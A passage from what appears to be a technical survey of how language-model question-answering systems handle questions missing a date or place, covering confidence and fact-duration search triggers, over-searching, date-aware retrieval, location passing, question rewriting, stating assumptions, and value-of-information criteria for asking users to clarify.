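| No reliable answer | The coach of a small club | Varied | Any document with the answer |

A confidence-based trigger would search in the last two cases, but a search settles only one of them. It would skip the second case, where a search is most needed.

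Cole and colleagues measured PaLM's confidence on questions that leave out the date or place by having it answer ten times and counting how many answers matched its main one. This count scored a correct answer above a wrong one 79.7% of the time on SituatedQA's time questions and 80.0% on its place questions, compared with 75.7% and 75.9% for the model's own probabilities. But they counted an answer as correct if it was right for any date or place in the data, so ten replies of "Padres" would count as well-founded confidence even if the Padres were the right answer for only one year. They also used a stricter score, which checked the answer against the model's own interpretation of the question. Neither score measures whether the answer was right for the person asking.

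Confidence was also much less useful on these questions. On unambiguous Natural Questions, PaLM could answer the 45.4% it was most sure of with 80% accuracy. On the time questions, the share it could answer that accurately fell to 13.5% under the lenient score and 2.4% under the strict one. PaLM had no access to documents in any of these tests.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that a model's answers alone can't show whether it lacks knowledge or the question has several right answers. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers and $p$ for the model's. The model's total uncertainty is then

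$$\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{several right answers}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{what the model has wrong}}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the true answers, which is zero if only one is right. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Suppose a model answers "1959" half the time and "1996" half the time. If half the people asking are in the United States and half in Nigeria, the model's distribution matches the true one and the second term is 0. If they are all in the United States, the second term is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so no calculation based only on them can distinguish the two cases.

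The general proof works the same way. For any model distribution over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be identical, which makes the error zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the error is at least $\log K$.

Tomov and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures on six versions of three models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They calculated how often each measure correctly identified which of two questions the model knew less about, where 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where the researchers treated each question as having a single answer, and from 0.49 to 0.67 on questions with several right answers.

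They left out questions that a user could clarify, reasoning that clarification removes the uncertainty. But until someone supplies the location, the system cannot distinguish the question about states from one with two right answers.

Another of their theorems explains the Soto problem. If a question has one right answer and a model's average error is low, a model that always gives the same answer is probably right. But the average error is high for facts that changed after training, because the model gets most of them wrong.

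Ambiguous questions might not produce varied answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a key detail removed. They argue that the first version calls for searching or declining to answer, the second for giving several answers, and the third for asking what the user meant. When a detail was missing, all three models they tested usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently. Similarly, *MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty scores got worse on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, but by much less than on questions that call for several answers at once. A question that seems to have only one answer may not make a model uncertain, even if the answer is different in another country.

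Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose treating missing knowledge and competing answers differently. They would train small classifiers on the model's internal activations to estimate how often a fact appeared in its training text and how many versions of it there were. The system would search if the fact was rare, and have the model reason for longer if there were several versions. In their example, the training text may name Thomas Tuchel, Graham Potter, Mauricio Pochettino and Enzo Maresca as head coach of Chelsea, and reasoning could help the model pick the latest.

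This could help a model choose the Yankees over the Padres, but it can't produce a name that wasn't in its training data. Dey and colleagues give Maresca as the current coach, but he left in January 2026, so a model trained before then would reach an outdated answer even after reasoning about the question. Their preliminary results also don't test the distinction. They used existing uncertainty measures to decide when Llama 2 7B should search, and this scored 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than always searching.

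### Triggers based on how long facts last

A system could instead estimate whether the fact has had time to change. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a model to predict how long a fact stays true. The training data came from Wikidata records and from news articles that mention a length of time, such as the term of a player's contract. If $d$ is the predicted duration and $m$ is the time between the model's training and the question, the rule is to lower the model's confidence when

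$$m > d.$$

The test used 322 SituatedQA questions, and the answers to 157 of them changed between 2018 and 2021. A T5 model trained on the 2018 answers got 36.0% right when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.4% when graded against the 2021 answers. Its confidence was also misleading, because a threshold that gave 55% accuracy on the 2018 answers gave only 27.2% on the 2021 ones. If the system had known exactly which answers had changed, the same threshold would have given 47.8%.

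The predictor was within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. Using these predictions to lower the model's confidence cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by 50% to 60%. Zhang and Choi also used the predictions to decide when a system should search instead of answering from memory.

This approach doesn't depend on how sure the model is, so it suits the Soto question better, but it can still fail. Suppose the predictor estimates that players stay with a team for four years. For a model trained on text up to the end of 2024 and asked in December 2026, $m = 2$, so the rule accepts "Padres". But Soto joined the Padres in August 2022, so the four years ended in August 2026 and the system should search. Zhang and Choi point out that an ideal rule would include the start date, which they left out for simplicity.

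A probability would be more useful than a yes/no rule. Suppose that a type of fact lasts $\mu$ years on average and is equally likely to change at any moment. If the model's answer was true at the end of its training text, the chance that it still holds $t$ years later is

$$P(\text{still true}) = e^{-t/\mu}.$$

For a fact that lasts four years on average, the chance that the remembered answer is still right is about 94% after three months, 78% after one year and 61% after two years. To keep that chance at 90% or higher, a system would have to start searching after about five months. If it compared $m$ with $d$ instead, it could wait four years, by which time the chance is only 37%.

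Both the average and the starting assumption can be wrong. Soto left the Padres before the model's training text ended, so the chance that the answer "Padres" was still correct was zero from the start.

The formula also fails for fixed terms of office, because the chance of a change isn't the same at every moment. Suppose a model's training text ends on 31 December 2024, and a user asks it on 1 February 2025 who the US president is. With an average of four years between changes, the formula gives the model's memory a 98% chance of being right. But Joe Biden's term ended on 20 January, so the answer was certain to have changed. For a model trained on text up to February 2025 and asked in December 2026, the formula gives only 63%, although the president's term runs until January 2029 and presidents almost always finish their terms.

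A more general version uses the date $s$ when the fact became true. Let $S(a)$ be the share of facts of that type that last at least $a$ years, $t_M$ the date when the training text ends, and $t_q$ the date of the question. Then

$$P(\text{still true}) = \frac{S(t_q - s)}{S(t_M - s)}.$$

If a fact is equally likely to change at any moment, $s$ cancels out and this becomes the simpler formula. For a presidency, $S$ stays close to 1 for four years and then drops sharply, so the start date matters a lot. World Cup winners and Olympic hosts also change on a schedule. A head coach can leave at any time, so the simpler formula fits better there, though many coaches leave at the end of a season.

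A simpler policy is to search whenever the answer could have changed. By the estimates in earlier sections, less than a fifth of Natural Questions have changing answers, so this would add fairly few searches. The policy needs a separate classifier to identify those questions, since models rarely use mutability well in their own reasoning.

None of these methods helps with place. The answer 1959 has been true for the United States for more than 65 years, so a duration predictor would treat it as very safe, even when the user is in Nigeria.

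### When searching makes things worse

A system has to decide when to search because searching uses resources and can make answers worse. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search can do harm when a question has no definite answer. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The unanswerable ones were about unknown facts, rested on a false premise or left out something essential. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" leaves out something essential, and its answerable counterpart is "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?"

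They tested nine models with and without a search tool that covered an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. For the unanswerable questions, a response was correct if it withheld a direct answer, for instance by asking what the user meant or explaining that the question was unclear. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. The average results (%) were:

| Type of question | Answerable version correct, no search | Answerable version correct, with search | Correctly withheld an answer, no search | Correctly withheld an answer, with search |
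|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Missing information | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |

For questions with missing information, search raised accuracy on the answerable versions by about 7 points and made models about 6 points less likely to withhold an answer. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from withholding 32.2% of the time to 13.2%. The average for the other eight models fell from 27.1% to 23.2%, and two of them withheld answers very slightly more often. The bigger problem is that models gave a definite answer more than 70% of the time even without search.

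When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while it became steadily worse at withholding answers. Models withheld more answers when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer. Ordinary documents rarely indicate that a question is missing a place. A page about Tbilisi, Georgia's capital, is unlikely to mention that the reader might have meant Atlanta.

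Xie and colleagues' standard for missing information fits the question about states better than the question about Soto. When the user's location is unknown, a search that returns pages on Alaska and Hawaii gives the model more reason to answer "1959" and less reason to ask where the user is. For Soto, withholding an answer would be unhelpful, because a recent document can show which team he plays for now.

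## Supplying the missing date or place

A search can find Soto's current team, but no search can find out which country the user is asking about. The remaining remedy is to complete the question itself. There are four ways to do so, and they differ mostly in what the system has to know:

| Repair | What the system has to know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add the date or place automatically | The current date, or the user's location | The user means another date or place |
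| Rewrite the question | The same, plus what the user probably meant | The rewriter adds a wrong detail |
| State the assumption in the answer | Which date or place the answer fits | The user overlooks it, or has to ask again |
| Ask the user | That something is missing, and what | The user spends time on a needless question |

### Adding the date or place automatically

In 2021, Zhang and Choi tried the simplest method, adding a short phrase with the date or place to the end of each SituatedQA question, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" or "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities in Tokyo?" They gave these longer questions to the same systems as before.

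For place, this worked well. The retrieval system's accuracy rose from 6.1% to 25.0%, and retraining it on questions in the new form added only a little more (26.5%). For time, the overall score fell slightly until they retrained the system (% exact match):

| Retrieval system | Answer never changes (400 questions) | Date on which the answer became true (923) | Date later in the answer's period (1,472) | All |
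|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question unchanged | 44.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Date added | 28.8 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Date added, system retrained | 39.8 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 23.0 |

The researchers themselves scored 57.0% on a sample of 100 time questions.

Without retraining, adding a date to the question helped only when it was the date the answer became true. Ray Allen took the record for three-point shots in 2011 and still held it in 2014. A passage about the record is likely to mention 2011 but not 2014, so "as of 2014" gives the search nothing to match. "In Nigeria" doesn't have this problem, because a passage with the Nigerian answer nearly always contains the word "Nigeria".

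Adding the date also lowered accuracy by 15 points on questions that don't need one. For example, "Who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film?" has the same answer with or without "as of 2019". The figures in the table imply that adding dates only to the questions that need one would have given an overall score of 20.8% without retraining. So a system needs a way to recognise time-dependent questions as well as access to the current date.

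### Searching for a date that the passage doesn't mention

In *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) confirmed that retrieval methods match dates too literally. They varied the dates in passages and the question wording ("before", "after", "as of"), and every method tested favoured passages containing the exact date in the question. They then edited 1,000 questions from SituatedQA and another dataset, TimeQA, so that the dates no longer matched the text but the answers stayed the same. For the SituatedQA questions, the share whose top passage contained the answer fell from 85.8% to 54.7%.

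Their remedy, MRAG, handles the subject and the date separately:

1. A language model splits the question into its main content and its time constraint, such as "as of 1988".
2. The system searches for the main content alone and ranks the best 100 passages by how well they match it.
3. It breaks those passages into sentences, because one passage may contain several dates that have nothing to do with the question. A language model also condenses each of the top five passages into a single sentence, in case the answer and its date are in different sentences.
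4. Each sentence gets a score for meaning and a score for time. The time score comes from a fixed rule that compares the date in the sentence with the constraint. The system multiplies the two scores and keeps the passages with the best sentences.

One test question asks who had the most home runs by two teammates in a season as of 1988. The best ordinary ranker chose a passage that mentions 1988 but is about a father and son. MRAG chose a passage about the two teammates who hit 115 home runs between them in 1961.

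MRAG put a passage that supports the answer among the top five for 59.2% of the edited SituatedQA questions, compared with 45.3% for that ranker. The gain in final answers was smaller, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 60.0% to 65.8%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 69.2% with MRAG's passages, 67.0% with ordinary retrieval and 69.0% from memory alone with step-by-step reasoning. Documents helped the 70B model much more on the more obscure subjects in TimeQA, where it scored 33.2% from memory and 58.0% with MRAG. MRAG takes about twice as much computing as ordinary retrieval.

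MRAG works only if the question already contains a date, so the system would first have to add "as of December 2026" to the question about Soto. The time score then has to favour the latest report before that date, because a report of Soto's 2022 move to the Padres predates it too.

A newer method, *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026), also uses fixed rules to interpret dates. It treats a bare year as 15 June of that year and searches a window that can widen from one to four years on either side of the target date. It does not derive a target date from phrases such as "last year", "since 2010" and "the predecessor", so "Who did Soto play for last year?" would need another step to turn "last year" into 2025.

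A model can also get the answer wrong after finding the right passages. GPT-5, the best model in the study by Yang and colleagues, still got only 68.0% of the temporal cases right. One of those cases asks which university a researcher attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State in the early 2000s. The other, a fictional article from December 2038, describes his 14 years at Macquarie University. The model has to subtract 14 from 2038 to work out that he was at Macquarie in 2030. The researchers count 93.5% of the temporal cases as needing at least two steps of inference.

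For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the order of the passages was probably part of the problem. Its score rose from 19.5% to 38.7% when the researchers adjusted its internal activations to weigh the passages more evenly. The same adjustment added less than a point to GPT-OSS-20B's score of 63.2%.

### Where the system puts today's date

A system can always get the current date from a clock, and many already pass it to the model. According to *Dating the Model* (2026), companies that sell access to models commonly insert the date before the prompt without showing the user. The default chat formats of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS do the same. But the practice varies. Phan and Nguyen (2026) checked one reseller in *ViAdminShift* and found that GPT-5.5 had the date in all seven attempts, while GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 did not have it.

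Phan and Nguyen also tested whether models use the date. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the province of thousands of wards. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned about the reform, since they usually named the new province when a question mentioned the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of wards.

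The researchers then put the same date in different places and counted how often models gave only the old province. They used 80 wards, no retrieved documents, and models that knew of the reform:

- With "today is" and the date in the system prompt, and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards.
- With "as of" and the date in the question, reasoning still off, the rate fell in all eight models compared. It remained between 10% and 86% in seven of them.
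- With "as of" in the question and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Even with reasoning on and today's date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 gave only the old province for 70% to 78% of wards.

Letting the model look up the date was no better. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns the current date. With reasoning off, five never used it. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

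One possible explanation is that a date in the system prompt shows when the conversation is happening, while "as of" specifies which period the question is about. However, the questions named districts that the reform had abolished, and a model could take this as a sign that the user meant the old map. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to do so, since they mostly gave the new province first when the question used a ward's new name. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the new ward names. These results come from one event, one language and mostly single runs.

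Adding a date still makes some models less accurate on questions whose answer has not changed, a side effect that Zhang and Choi saw in 2021. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 became 18 to 21 points less accurate on wards whose province had not changed, because they wrongly placed those wards in a neighbouring province. The accuracy of GPT-6 and several Claude models changed by no more than 3 points on the same kind of question.

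Dates on the retrieved passages made little difference. Seven small models that did not know of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time when given an old and a new passage from the same kind of source. Stating each passage's date lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. The five models in this test that knew of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, but they also differed from the other seven in size or provider.

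### Passing on the user's location

A missing place is harder to supply than a missing date because the system has no equivalent of a clock for location. *Location, Location, Generation*, the October 2026 audit of search tools, found that OpenAI's and Google's tools locate users differently. OpenAI's tool, running a small GPT-5.4 model, uses the city that the application declares and ignores the network connection. Google's, running a small Gemini 3.1 model, uses the country of the network connection and ignores declared coordinates.

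With a declared city, OpenAI's model included the place in every search for questions about nearby things, but in only 48% of its searches for other place-dependent questions, such as those about taxes and laws. For example, "credit unions in my area" became a search for credit unions in Boise, Idaho. Its search engine partly made up for the missing places by favouring local results on its own. Some of the printed Gemini searches include the year as well as the country, as in "cheapest grocery stores in US 2026".

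When the application gave no location, OpenAI's model asked for a ZIP code or city in reply to 63% of the questions about nearby things. When it searched anyway, its sources resembled those for American cities much more than those for other countries. The words "near me" make it obvious that a location is missing, but the question about states has no such words, so the model could easily answer it for the United States without asking.

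Both methods can guess wrong. A Nigerian in London who asks when states were last created probably means Nigeria, but a system that infers location from the network would assume Britain. It would also misplace anyone whose connection runs through another country, which is how the researchers produced most of their network locations. Gemini's sources differed between countries even for questions with no local element, such as "best robot vacuum", so a wrong guess affects those questions too.

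The two methods also differ in privacy. An application can leave the declared location blank or give only a country, but a user can't easily hide the country of a network connection. A country is enough to answer the question about states, while a question about sales tax in the United States needs at least the state. A ZIP code reveals more than either question needs. Col and Chan found that a location supplied with every prompt can turn up in replies that have nothing to do with place.

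These tests measured which sources models used, not whether their answers were right for the user. *MAPLE* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does. Some of its questions, such as "Which football league is the top flight?", leave out the country, which the benchmark gives in the surrounding text. Each of these questions is paired with a second country where the answer is different, so a model that ignores the location can't get both right.

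### Rewriting the question

Rewriting can fix more than a missing date or place, because a language model can change any part of the question. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the questions their classifier had labelled underspecified. Each model then answered, without any documents, the questions the other had rewritten. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% and Gemini's from 38.8% to 50.0%. GPT-4o also gained 17 points on both HotpotQA and FRAMES. Only Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell, from 76.0% to 74.4%.

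These gains are an upper bound, because the rewriter saw the reference answers. For "Who is the richest club in the championship?", a model that knows the answer is Manchester City can work out that the user meant the Premier League, while a live system would have to guess. Huang and colleagues checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, so the models are unlikely to have simply copied the answers from the questions. But a rewriter can use the answer to choose the right interpretation without repeating any of its words. Even with the answers available to the rewriter, the classifier labelled between 14% and 36% of the rewritten questions underspecified.

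Phan and Nguyen tested rewriting under more realistic conditions. DeepSeek's model received the current date but not the answers, and rewrote each question before another model answered it. All six answering models became less likely to give only the old province. But the rewriter inserted the old province as fact into 7 of the 80 questions, and accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 8 to 12 points. A rewriter whose stored knowledge still has Soto on the Padres could similarly add "Padres outfielder Juan Soto" to the question, and the search would then favour old articles.

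Adding the place only to the search query, as OpenAI's model did for Boise, avoids part of this risk. The user's words stay in the prompt, and the model can compare them with the search results.

### Stating the assumption in the answer

A system that doesn't have the user's location can still state which place its answer applies to. For example, a user in Lagos who reads "1959, for the United States" can see that the answer is not for Nigeria. This requires no personal data or extra turn, but the model has to identify the place its answer applies to.

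A missing date is often harder to supply than a missing place. Suppose a model recalls that Juan Soto plays for the Padres and adds "as of 2024" because its training text ends that year. The answer would be wrong, since Soto was with the Yankees in 2024. A date from the retrieved passage is safer than one the model infers from its training cutoff.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how often models state an assumption unprompted. They tested deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. To see what people leave out, they collected 176 cases in which one of three junior researchers asked an agent a question and later asked it again with more detail. The first version lacked the scope (time, place, population or field) in 45% of cases, an exact technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

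They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and graded each report against the original question. Of the single changes, removing preferences lowered scores the least. Replacing exact terms with vague ones led to the lowest average scores on two benchmarks, and removing the scope did on the third. On ResearchQA, for example, the agent DR Tulu scored 0.79 out of 1 with complete questions, 0.69 without preferences, 0.62 without the scope, 0.57 with vague terms and 0.29 with all three changes. The averages cover different sets of questions, because not every question contained all three kinds of detail. Scope also includes more than dates and places, so the study doesn't isolate their effect.

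The cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as before, though the reports were less useful to the user. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader of such a well-cited report would see no sign that the subject had changed.

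The agents rarely recognised that anything was missing. The table gives the percentage of runs, as a range across the three benchmarks:

| Agent and what the question lacked | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, scope | 0 | 6.6–41.7 | 58.3–93.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools, scope | 0–1.7 | 5.2–42.9 | 57.1–93.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, scope | 0 | 2.6–15.3 | 84.7–97.4 |
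| DR Tulu, all three | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools, all three | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, all three | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

When only the scope was missing, the agents almost never asked. GPT-5.4 asked somewhat more often when vague words replaced exact terms (in 9.5% of runs on two benchmarks and none on the third), and most often when all three kinds of detail were missing.

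Stating an assumption did not reliably improve the reports. For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no sign of noticing the omission. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious omissions, in which case stating the assumption didn't cause the loss. The grading also gives no credit for the warning, so a report that assumes the wrong population scores badly even if it states the assumption, which would let the reader catch the mistake.

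An answer that gives both versions can cause errors when software reads it. Claude Fable 5.1 often answered Phan and Nguyen's questions with the old province and then mentioned the change. A person would learn both facts, but a program that records only the first province named would get the outdated one.

### Asking the user

Asking is the most reliable way to learn what the user meant, but it costs the user time. Several 2026 papers treat this as a problem of the value of information. Let $p(d \mid q)$ be the probability that the user means interpretation $d$, let $u(a, d)$ be how useful answer $a$ is in that case, and let $c$ be the cost of asking. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

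$$\sum_d p(d \mid q) \max_a u(a, d) \;-\; \max_a \sum_d p(d \mid q)\, u(a, d) \;>\; c.$$

The first term is the expected value of answering after the user replies, and the second is the value of the best answer the system can give now. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each interpretation has a different answer, the left side becomes $1 - \max_d p(d \mid q)$, the chance that the system's best guess is wrong.

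In the Soto example, a system might be 95% sure that the user means today. Asking gains 0.05, which probably isn't worth the interruption. In the states example, a system that knows nothing about the user might give the United States a probability of 60%, so asking gains 0.4. If the system knows that the user is in Nigeria, the gain almost disappears. These probabilities are illustrative, and a real system has to estimate them. A model with a strong American default might put 99% on the United States, and under the formula it would then not ask.

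*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to ambiguous questions. A language model lists possible interpretations with weights, drafts an answer, and estimates the answer's expected value across those interpretations. The agent then compares this with the value of asking the user to clarify. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to recover what users left out without asking for more effort than users are willing to give.

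Before asking, an agent can also try to find the missing detail itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person supervising several tasks at once, where each question about one task takes attention the others may need. Searching spares that attention, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. By this reasoning, a system should search for Soto's team before asking, since a recent article can settle it. For the states, it should ask immediately if it has no location, because it can't find the user's country by searching the web.

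Newer benchmarks test whether search agents can ask users for clarification. *InteractComp* (2025) gives agents ambiguous queries that they must clarify with the user before a search can succeed. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) criticises the yes-or-no replies in *InteractComp*, because real users describe what they want. Agents may also ask poor questions. In UserBench, a travel-planning benchmark that *InteractComp* cites, agents uncovered fewer than 30% of users' preferences by asking.

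Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends on the task. Before a long research report, answering one question takes less effort than reading the wrong report, working out what went wrong and running the search again. For a short factual question, a clarifying question may take the user longer to deal with than the answer would have. The system can instead give a combined answer of the kind that Cattan and colleagues recommend, which is easy to read for two countries but tedious for twenty. For the question about states, a system without the user's location could reply "1959 in the United States; which country do you mean?" An American gets the answer at once, and someone in Lagos needs one more turn.
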